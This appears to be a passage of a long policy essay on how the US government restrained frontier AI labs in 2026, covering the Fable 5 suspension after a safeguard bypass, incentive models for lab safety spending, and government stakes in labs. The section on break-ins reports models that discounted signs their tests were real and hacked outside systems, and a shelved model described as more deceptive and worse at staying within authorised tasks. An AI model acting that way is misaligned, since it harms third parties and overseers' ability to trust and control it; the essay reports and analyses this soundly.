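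Trump signed a milder version of the order on June 2, without a ceremony. It cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30. Politico called this change a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that its section on this process does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* advised clients that the government had no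 veto and that developers kept control of their release dates.

The order therefore gave labs some protection from restraint that did not depend on officials choosing to be lenient. But it disclaimed only new powers under the order itself. Existing laws remained in place, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

State governments could have filled the gap, but the administration has tried to stop them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, according to the newsletter essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress adopt a single federal approach.

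The state laws on AI labs are modest. California and New York require labs to publish their safety plans and test results. New York's law was first drafted to impose safety duties but was changed to impose disclosure duties, with reports due within 72 hours and penalties of up to $3 million. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was taking in that much revenue about every 80 minutes. A lab that published an alarming test result and released the model anyway might have fully met its disclosure duties. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports these laws but says that a government power to block a release would go beyond current law and the bills before Congress.

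### The suspension of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports a later quarrel over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about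 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to the lab, but the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also gives suspected Chinese access to Mythos as one reason for the limits.

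The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers had found that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about this on June 11. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

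By Anthropic's account, officials called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model, including its own foreign employees, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The United States had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

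Officials and Anthropic still disagree about what happened. The officials' version comes mainly from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* and from David Sacks, by then an informal adviser, whose account appeared in Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave its version in the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), and people close to the company added details.

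| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | They had told the company that this would be the first test of the new order | It had worked with the government on testing the safeguards and told it about the release in advance |
| The danger | The bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos | The bypass revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
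| The first calls | The company brushed off the concern, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act | The callers gave no details, and the company never refused to fix anything |
| The reason for the controls | The company's "recklessness" left no other choice | "A misunderstanding" |

The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

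The dispute about conduct is harder to settle because both sides rely on unnamed people. Even Anthropic's side was not quite consistent, since one source said that the government had not objected to the release, while *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company claimed explicit approval. Anthropic could also have been right about the bypass and still have handled the officials badly. It had spent two months explaining that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, so officials had some reason to be alarmed when they heard that the public could access it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post in which the security researcher Peter Girnus made a similar point, saying that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

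Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, although the June 2 order had created no approval process.

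### How much an 18-day halt proves

The episode is strong evidence that the government will act against an important lab. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its last funding round and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials restricted its best product within about a day of hearing from Jassy, even though the same administration had softened its order to avoid slowing the race with China. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and OpenAI complied, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

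But the halt was short. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that it could not have lasted, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered similar abilities and stayed on sale throughout. On this view, the order gave a rival an advantage and took a useful tool away from American defenders, while doing little for national security. If this is right, even serious officials will find it hard to restrain a single lab for long unless they also restrain its competitors.

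A short halt is not necessarily a lenient one, though. A regulator that grounds an aircraft until the manufacturer repairs it has done its job, whether that takes 18 days or 20 months, the length of the American grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Anthropic did make a repair, but by its own account the fault had never been dangerous. If so, officials lifted the controls on a model that should have been on sale all along, and the episode does not show how long they would keep controls on a model that was dangerous and hard to fix. That would be the proper test of forbearance, because the pressure to lift the controls would grow every week.

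The length of a halt also affects how much care it encourages. In the simple model of a lab's safety spending, a halt cost the lab $50 billion. Suppose the lab earns $50 billion a year and a halt lasts 18 days, so that it loses about $2.5 billion. If the lab expects every halt to be that brief, and to end once it has removed the danger, the most it will pay for the safety step falls from $4.4 billion to $0.6 billion. That is less than the $2.0 billion it would pay if it expected no halts, because officials now catch most of its mistakes and each halt costs it only $2.5 billion. The public is still safer with brief halts than with none. If the step costs $3 billion, the lab skips it either way, and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.06 percent with brief halts and 0.3 percent without them.

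Anthropic kept selling its older models, so it lost much less than all its revenue. The more serious loss was probably to its reputation, since buyers and investors might stop relying on it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on customers around the world adopting their best models, and Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, saw the planned share sale as a reason for Anthropic to settle its dispute with the government. The sale went ahead five months later and set a record. Fast-growing revenue explains much of the demand for the shares, but investors evidently did not expect the government to keep the company's models off the market for long.

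It is unclear how far the case applies to other labs, because officials may have been quicker to act against a company they already disliked. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and the request to OpenAI suggests that the concern about hacking was real. Still, OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an ultimatum after its release. A lab on good terms with the White House might therefore expect gentler treatment.

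### Models that broke into real systems

Later that summer officials had a more serious reason to intervene. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of the models, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

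The government does not appear to have suspended any of these models. On September 29 the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. After a summit with China that month, the administration also announced a channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios. The liability limits that the White House requested in November would make such break-ins cheaper for the labs responsible.

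The accord does not bind the labs, but it is becoming more specific. On December 3, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and of the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals. One is to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Auditors could matter a great deal if they can see the models before release and report what they find. If a lab can ignore their findings without consequence, though, the audits will provide information but do little to restrain it.

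This looks inconsistent with the treatment of Fable. A bypass with no known victim led to an emergency order, while break-ins at other companies led to more cooperation. There are defensible reasons for the difference. The labs disclosed or confirmed the incidents, and punishing them for it might mean the government hears about fewer in future. The break-ins also happened during tests, so withdrawing a product from the public would not have prevented them. But an official could have ordered the labs to stop such tests until somebody had checked the connections, which would have stopped the hazard without punishing the labs for reporting it.

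### The request to pause cryptography research

The most recent case concerns research rather than a product. In early December 2026, according to a Digg summary of a *New York Times* report, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. It wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The labs had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

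On December 5 the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

It is too early to know who will prevail. The labs may have felt free to decline because the agency had only asked. But they did part of what it presumably wanted, and six months earlier a demand made by telephone had become a legal order within an afternoon. A lab that remembers this may treat a request almost as a command.

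It is also not obvious that the agency's request would make everyone safer. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

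National security agencies deal with hacking and codebreaking every day, but not with biological accidents or loss of control. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the June order as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than wider AI safety. A lab can therefore expect officials to act quickly if its model might help someone attack a bank. It has much less evidence that they would act if the model tried to avoid correction by its developers. This is one of the dangers for which restraint matters most, because the harm may be permanent.

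### Labs that ask for restraint

In early June 2026, before the dispute over Fable, Amodei argued that developers of frontier models should face mandatory tests and audits, and that the government should be able to block or reverse a release if outside assessors found unacceptable risks. A company that only wanted to take risks at other people's expense would not ask the government to restrain it.

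Anthropic's proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations by companies that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would let the government block or deter dangerous releases, and it would impose fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic also opposes any federal law that overrides the states' safety rules unless that law is at least as strong as the proposal.

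Sacks offered a different explanation in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors more than itself. The size thresholds count against part of this charge, because they exempt the start-ups that a large company would most like to burden. But they still cover OpenAI, Google and Meta, and a lab that has already paid for extensive testing loses less than its rivals when testing becomes compulsory. A lab can also use warnings about danger to advertise how powerful its product is.

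A sceptic might add that a company risks little by requesting a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. When the June directive did restrain Anthropic, the company protested. According to Politico, as cited by Bove, Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic answered that it wanted a power to block releases under a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and that the directive did not follow such a process. That position is coherent, and Anthropic held it before the directive. It would be more persuasive if a regulator followed such a process and Anthropic accepted the resulting block despite thinking it mistaken.

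A lab can want regulation while cutting corners. If it would lose business by delaying a release alone, it can gain from a law that delays its rivals too. Until such a law exists, the lab may sincerely dislike the leniency it expects and still take less care because of it.

Withholding a model is better evidence than a policy paper, because the lab gives something up immediately. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. No official is known to have demanded the decision.

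However, the shelving fits the simple model better than it first seems to. Customers who let an AI agent work unsupervised do not want one that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold its AI model back. It also had the example of Fable, and a lab that fears an order to withdraw a model may prefer to delay it quietly. If that was OpenAI's reason, it shelved the model because it expected to be restrained. Its sacrifice was also limited, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

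Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company, where employees may keep using it. Partly for this reason, Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, would not tie the main safety check to the release date. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company about every three months. Commercial pressure to hurry is greatest just before a launch, which is when pre-release tests take place.

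Even if these explanations are right, OpenAI may have held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because its staff thought releasing it would be wrong. People who run labs can fear a catastrophe and act on that fear. The case shows that a lab will sometimes give up a month or two of sales, but we can't infer from it what the same lab would do if the delay were a year and a rival were about to overtake it.

### Unpredictable restraint

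A lab that cannot predict when the government will stop it may have no more reason to be careful than a lab that is protected from restraint. The threat of being stopped encourages care only to the extent that care makes being stopped less likely.

Let s be the chance that officials halt a dangerous model and r the chance that they halt a safe one. If a safety step lowers the chance that a model is dangerous by x, it lowers the chance of a halt by x(s − r), so as a way of avoiding halts it is worth

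x(s − r)D,

where D is again the cost of a halt. With the earlier figures, x is ten percentage points and D is $50 billion.

| Regulator | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted | Value of the step in avoiding a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and accurate | 80 percent | None | $4.0 billion |
| Strict but prone to false alarms | 80 percent | 40 percent | $2.0 billion |
| Arbitrary | 40 percent | 40 percent | Nothing |
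| Lenient | None | None | Nothing |

Under the arbitrary regulator, the lab expects to lose $20 billion on every release, and the safety step does not reduce that loss. The lab will look for other ways to reduce it, and might hire lobbyists, flatter officials or launch its products in another country first. After the Fable order, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". If that is how a lab gets its model back, spending on relations with the White House may help it more than spending on testing.

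Uncertainty can make a lab more careful, because a lab that does not know how safe its models must be may leave a margin. Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless requests than the old one, which a company might accept to avoid another order. But uncertainty encourages caution only if officials are more likely to stop dangerous models than safe ones, and labs direct the extra effort towards whatever alarmed officials last time. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts worry that labs will now remove abilities that defenders use to find flaws in their own systems. A lab could do that and still neglect the risk of losing control of a model.

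Sudden orders may also discourage information sharing. Anthropic had told the government about its release beforehand, and the order followed a report by one of Anthropic's investors. Other labs may reconsider letting partners test their models so freely, and partners who find a fault may hesitate to tell officials if doing so could cause a worldwide shutdown.

Doubts about the legal basis for the controls add to the uncertainty. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the export control letter was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not designed those powers for models that people use over the internet, and because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. A lab that expects to win in court will take less notice of the next letter, but one that cannot afford weeks of litigation will obey it whether or not it is lawful.

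A published rule would remove much of this problem. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun work on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The score would depend on how much a bypass adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the method. Officials could then say in advance which score would lead them to suspend a model, and a lab could work to stay below it. However, the companies writing the scale have an interest in making the highest scores rare.

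The government's own system is less open. The June order makes the test of hacking ability classified and lets officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had still not released its framework and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, though he considered it a licensing system in all but name. Secrecy is understandable for a test that might teach attackers what to look for. But if only officials and the labs know the standard, officials could choose not to apply it to a favoured lab without the public, the lab's insurers or its competitors finding out.

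## Whether the two protections replace or strengthen each other

If officials tend to offer a lab either regulatory leniency or a bailout, but not both, the lab still has reason to fear financial failure or regulatory penalties, whereas a lab that tends to be offered both may have little reason to fear either.

In the simple model of a lab's safety spending, a lab under a strict regulator would pay $4.4 billion for a safety step, and a promise of certain rescue lowers that by only $0.4 billion. If there is an even chance of leniency, the same promise lowers what the lab would pay by $1.2 billion. If leniency is certain, the lab's only reason to pay is fear of ruin, and the promise eliminates the entire $2.0 billion it would otherwise pay.

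The lab therefore has to guess how likely each protection is and how likely they are to occur together. Suppose it gives a full rescue and leniency a 50% chance each.

| What the lab expects from the state | Most it will pay for the step |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two | $3.0 billion |
| Either, both or neither, with no connection between them | $2.6 billion |
| Both or neither | $2.2 billion |

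A lab would take a step costing $2.8 billion only in the first case.

### Backlash and bailout

Trout argues that anyone who expects an AI disaster to provoke a regulatory backlash must think charity hazard less likely, because the two are "mutually exclusive to an extent". This is plausible, since voters angry enough to want an industry shut down are unlikely to want to pay its debts.

Trout's claim concerns what happens after an accident, while forbearance causes most of its harm before one. A government can be lenient until a disaster and harsh afterward. If backlashes and bailouts rarely occur together, a lab that expects to escape a backlash has more reason to expect a bailout. Since a backlash is the opposite of leniency, Trout's claim implies that leniency and bailouts would tend to occur together after an accident.

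Three large accidents give the claim mixed support: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and the meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, which Trout cites as another case of backlash.

| Accident | What the authorities halted | Who paid | Was the firm rescued? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The plant's undamaged reactor, for six and a half years, and new operating licences, for about a year | The owner and its customers, insurers, other nuclear companies, two states and the federal government | Partly, through help with the clean-up |
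| *Deepwater Horizon*, 2010 | Deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, for about four and a half months | Mostly BP, which spent more than $60 billion | No |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Nearly all of Japan's reactors, for several years | The operator, TEPCO, with money that the state advanced and that nuclear companies repay over decades | Yes, and the state took control |

The owner of Three Mile Island came close to bankruptcy and paid its shareholders no dividend for years. In 1981 Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, proposed a plan to share the remaining $760 million of clean-up costs, under which the federal government would pay about a quarter. Congress also kept the cap on nuclear liability. The owner thus received modest help during a long and expensive shutdown.

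*Deepwater Horizon* fits Trout's claim better. The government stopped the drilling, billed the companies for its emergency work and offered no bailout. But BP was rich enough to set up a $20 billion fund for claims within two months, so the government never had to choose between rescuing the company and leaving victims unpaid.

Japan did have to choose, because TEPCO supplied electricity to Tokyo and owed far more compensation than it could pay. In 2012 the government put one trillion yen, about $12.5 billion at the time, into the company and took majority voting control. The shareholders' stake shrank but did not disappear, and the bondholders kept their claims. TEPCO thus received a very large rescue while the nuclear industry faced one of the harshest backlashes any industry has faced.

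In these cases, whether a firm was rescued seems to have depended less on public anger than on whether the firm could pay for the damage and whether the country could do without it. A lab that had caused a catastrophe could not pay, and if the armed forces relied on its models, its position would be closer to TEPCO's than to BP's.

A backlash can still restore some of the incentive for caution that a rescue removes. Suppose a lab is certain of both leniency and rescue, but expects regulators to respond to a catastrophe by keeping its models off the market long enough to cost its owners $300 billion. The lab will then pay up to $0.6 billion for the safety step instead of nothing. The sum is small because the owners lose the $300 billion only if a catastrophe happens.

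The backlash would also hurt labs that had done nothing wrong. If four rivals each lost $300 billion too, the industry would lose $1.5 trillion, but the careless lab would take only its own fifth into account. Trout sees this as a free-rider problem, in which a developer that cuts corners passes most of the cost to its competitors.

### Leniency instead of a bailout

An official who wants to keep a struggling lab alive can ask for a loan or let the lab sell a model that should be tested more first. The loan costs money, probably needs a vote in Congress and will appear in the budget, while the early release needs only a signature. Regulators in the 1980s faced a similar choice when they lacked the cash to close insolvent thrifts, and they let the thrifts stay open.

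Suppose a lab needs $10 billion to survive the year, and its new AI system would earn that much if it went on sale now. If the regulator allows the sale, the government avoids making a $10 billion loan, some of which the lab might never repay. In the simple model, a lenient regulator adds $40 billion to the average harm even if the lab takes the safety step. Leniency is therefore much more expensive than the loan, but the $40 billion comes from an extra 0.08 percent chance of a catastrophe, so the official who chose leniency will almost certainly never have to explain the decision.

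A ban on AI bailouts could therefore make regulatory leniency more attractive, since it is a less visible form of help. The Revolving Door Project's pledge, which would commit Democrats to refusing the industry public money, would not stop an official from waiving a test. A ban would work better if it also required officials to publish every waiver and the reason for it.

Money can also replace leniency. An official might hesitate to halt a lab whose models run hospital systems, as regulators hesitated to press Continental Illinois. If the government had already arranged to keep an older, safer model running for those hospitals, the official could order the halt with less fear. This support protects users but gives the lab's owners nothing, so it makes the lab easier to restrain without weakening the penalty for an accident.

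Officials have shown little sign yet of trading one protection for the other in AI. The labs the government restrained in June 2026 had plenty of investors, so nobody had to decide whether to bail them out. The argument will matter more if a lab runs short of money while it has a questionable model ready to sell.

### A government with money in the labs

Once the state has put money into a lab, it has something to lose by stopping the lab. Officials therefore do not choose between the two protections afresh each time, although the argument for replacement depends on their doing so.

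A loan guarantee shows this most simply. In the earlier example of a guaranteed data centre, taxpayers lost $5 billion when the project failed. If the project's main tenant is a lab that a long halt would bankrupt, an official who orders the halt also triggers that loss. The guarantee that protects lenders therefore also gives the state a reason not to restrain the lab. A government that uses a lab's models for intelligence work has a similar reason, though it would lose a capability instead of money.

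Leniency can also make a later rescue more likely. A lab that grows quickly because regulators don't stop it will have more lenders and more customers who depend on it. If officials approved a model that went on to cause a disaster, the lab could argue that they were partly responsible and that the government should pay part of the cost.

These concerns became more concrete in July 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the federal government 5 percent of its shares. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Sam Altman suggested that every leading American lab contribute the same share to a public fund modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend.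 The talks were at an early stage, none of the other labs had agreed to take part, and neither OpenAI nor the government has announced a deal.

The report appeared six days after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government "a vested interest" whenever it considered limiting one of OpenAI's releases. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. But the timing is weaker evidence of that motive than it seems, because Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, long before the delay.

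Some observers think a government stake in an AI company would offer both protections. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want one as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Patterson and Mallaby discuss OpenAI's motive in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby thinks the company is short of money and wants to show investors that the state will not let it fail. Patterson doubts this, because OpenAI can raise plenty of capital.

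Mallaby's best evidence is Intel, in which the government took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. He cites a *New York Times* report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called the heads of other technology companies and asked them to consider Intel as a supplier. Intel's shares rose by nearly 400 percent in less than a year, partly because the chip industry was booming. A government that owns part of a company and promotes its products this energetically may be slow to take them off the market.

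### How much a stake would change an official's decision

In the simple model, a halt costs the lab $50 billion, so a government that owns 5 percent of the shares would lose $2.5 billion and one that owns half would lose $25 billion. If a catastrophe would do $50 trillion of harm and the government counted all of it, the 5 percent owner should order a halt whenever the release had more than a one-in-20,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and the half-owner should do so whenever the chance was above one in 2,000. A dangerous AI model in the example has a one-in-50 chance, so neither stake should affect the decision once officials know that a model is dangerous.

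The stake matters when officials are unsure of the danger, or when they give little weight to a disaster that may never happen. The loss on the shares would be certain and public. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter essay by scenarica, describes a hypothetical six-month hold that cuts OpenAI's value by a tenth. The public's 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and the fund's manager, whose duty is to earn a return, would have to say so when officials discussed the hold. None of this requires corruption, and scenarica expects the harm to come from many small, defensible decisions over years.

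*Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, also warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would lower the value of a firm the government partly owns. Tech Policy Press adds that a government that owns part of a company may be less willing to make it pay for the harm its products do. If so, partial government ownership would weaken both the enforcement of rules before an accident and liability after one.

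The scenarica essay prefers a tax on AI companies because a state that only taxes a lab can still say no to it. The difference between a tax and a shareholding is smaller than this suggests, because the federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits, which gives it a larger interest in a profitable lab's income than a 5 percent stake would. A tax does have two advantages. It treats every lab alike, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would give the government a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals. And a halt's effect on future tax receipts can't be looked up daily, as its effect on a share price can.

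There is some evidence from outside AI that revenue makes regulators more lenient. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, the agency that policed offshore drilling also collected billions of dollars a year in oil and gas revenue for the government. In 2009 it excused BP's well from a detailed environmental review. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency broken up to separate safety enforcement from revenue collection. The agency had other weaknesses, including too few inspectors, so the revenue may not explain its leniency.

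In a more recent case, Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China in exchange for export licences. The United States restricts these exports for national security reasons, and it now earns money from each sale it allows.

### Owning half

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own much more of the labs, and for the opposite purpose. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, describes a bill introduced on June 18, 2026, that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use the shares' voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would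 confirm them. Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

This is the strongest defence of public ownership as a safety measure. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also proposes that the government fill as many seats on each board as the other shareholders do. A director can ask for internal test results and object before a project starts, while a regulator may hear of a model only when the lab is ready to release it. Board seats could therefore help the government oversee models that labs use internally and never sell, since tests tied to a release date miss those models.

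But the government has already shown that it can stop a release without owning shares. In June it lacked a clear standard and a transparent process, and shares would supply neither. A 5 percent stake with no board seat would create a conflict of interest without adding much information or control.

Sanders's plan would also give the public a great deal to lose. His office values the fund at $7 trillion and suggests an annual dividend of 5 percent, or more than $1,000 a person. If halts across the industry cut the fund's value by a tenth, the dividend would fall by about $100 each. Asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders said the public could not lose money because it would be getting the shares without buying them (Fortune, 2026). The public would indeed have no purchase price to lose, but people who had come to rely on a yearly cheque would notice if it shrank and would complain to their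 representatives.

The same stake would make bailouts harder to refuse. If a lab worth $1 trillion went bankrupt after an accident, the fund would lose $500 billion. Members of Congress could then defend a rescue as protecting the public's savings, though it would also benefit the private owners of the other half. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but the bill would make the public the largest owner of those companies.

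### The R Street Institute's objections

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both plans because it fears too much state control. In *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026), it argues that even a minority stake becomes a powerful means of control when politicians can influence business decisions, and that the usual results are stagnation, cronyism and competitive decline. Its examples include Germany's slow progress on broadband while the state held shares in Deutsche Telekom, and Airbus, where the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. According to the institute, Airbus's chief executive called the interference "a poison".

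R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that officials who co-own AI systems would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support. It instead favors addressing AI's dangers through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

If the institute is right that owners intervene, the fear that a stake would make the government passive is exaggerated. The institute complains that state ownership makes companies less willing to take risks. That is a drawback for a phone network, but it could be a benefit for a lab that might cause a catastrophe. However, the governments in these examples intervened to protect jobs and national prestige. A government that owned part of a lab might use its votes to demand a release before China's just as readily as to demand another month of tests.

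Tech Policy Press calls for firewalls between the state's roles as shareholder, customer and regulator, and a firm rule that ownership brings no immunity. The financial crisis offers precedents for keeping ownership at a distance. Patterson notes that the government came to own about 92 percent of AIG and 60 percent of General Motors, then sold its last shares in both within about five years. According to scenarica, officials deliberately made most of the crisis-era stakes temporary and non-voting. But such passive stakes lack the votes and board seats that are Sanders's main reason for wanting shares.

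A firewall would also have to separate people who currently do both jobs. Lutnick signed the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its models, and reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval. Altman also discussed the 5 percent stake with him. Semafor reported that Lutnick wanted any shares in AI companies to go into a sovereign wealth fund.
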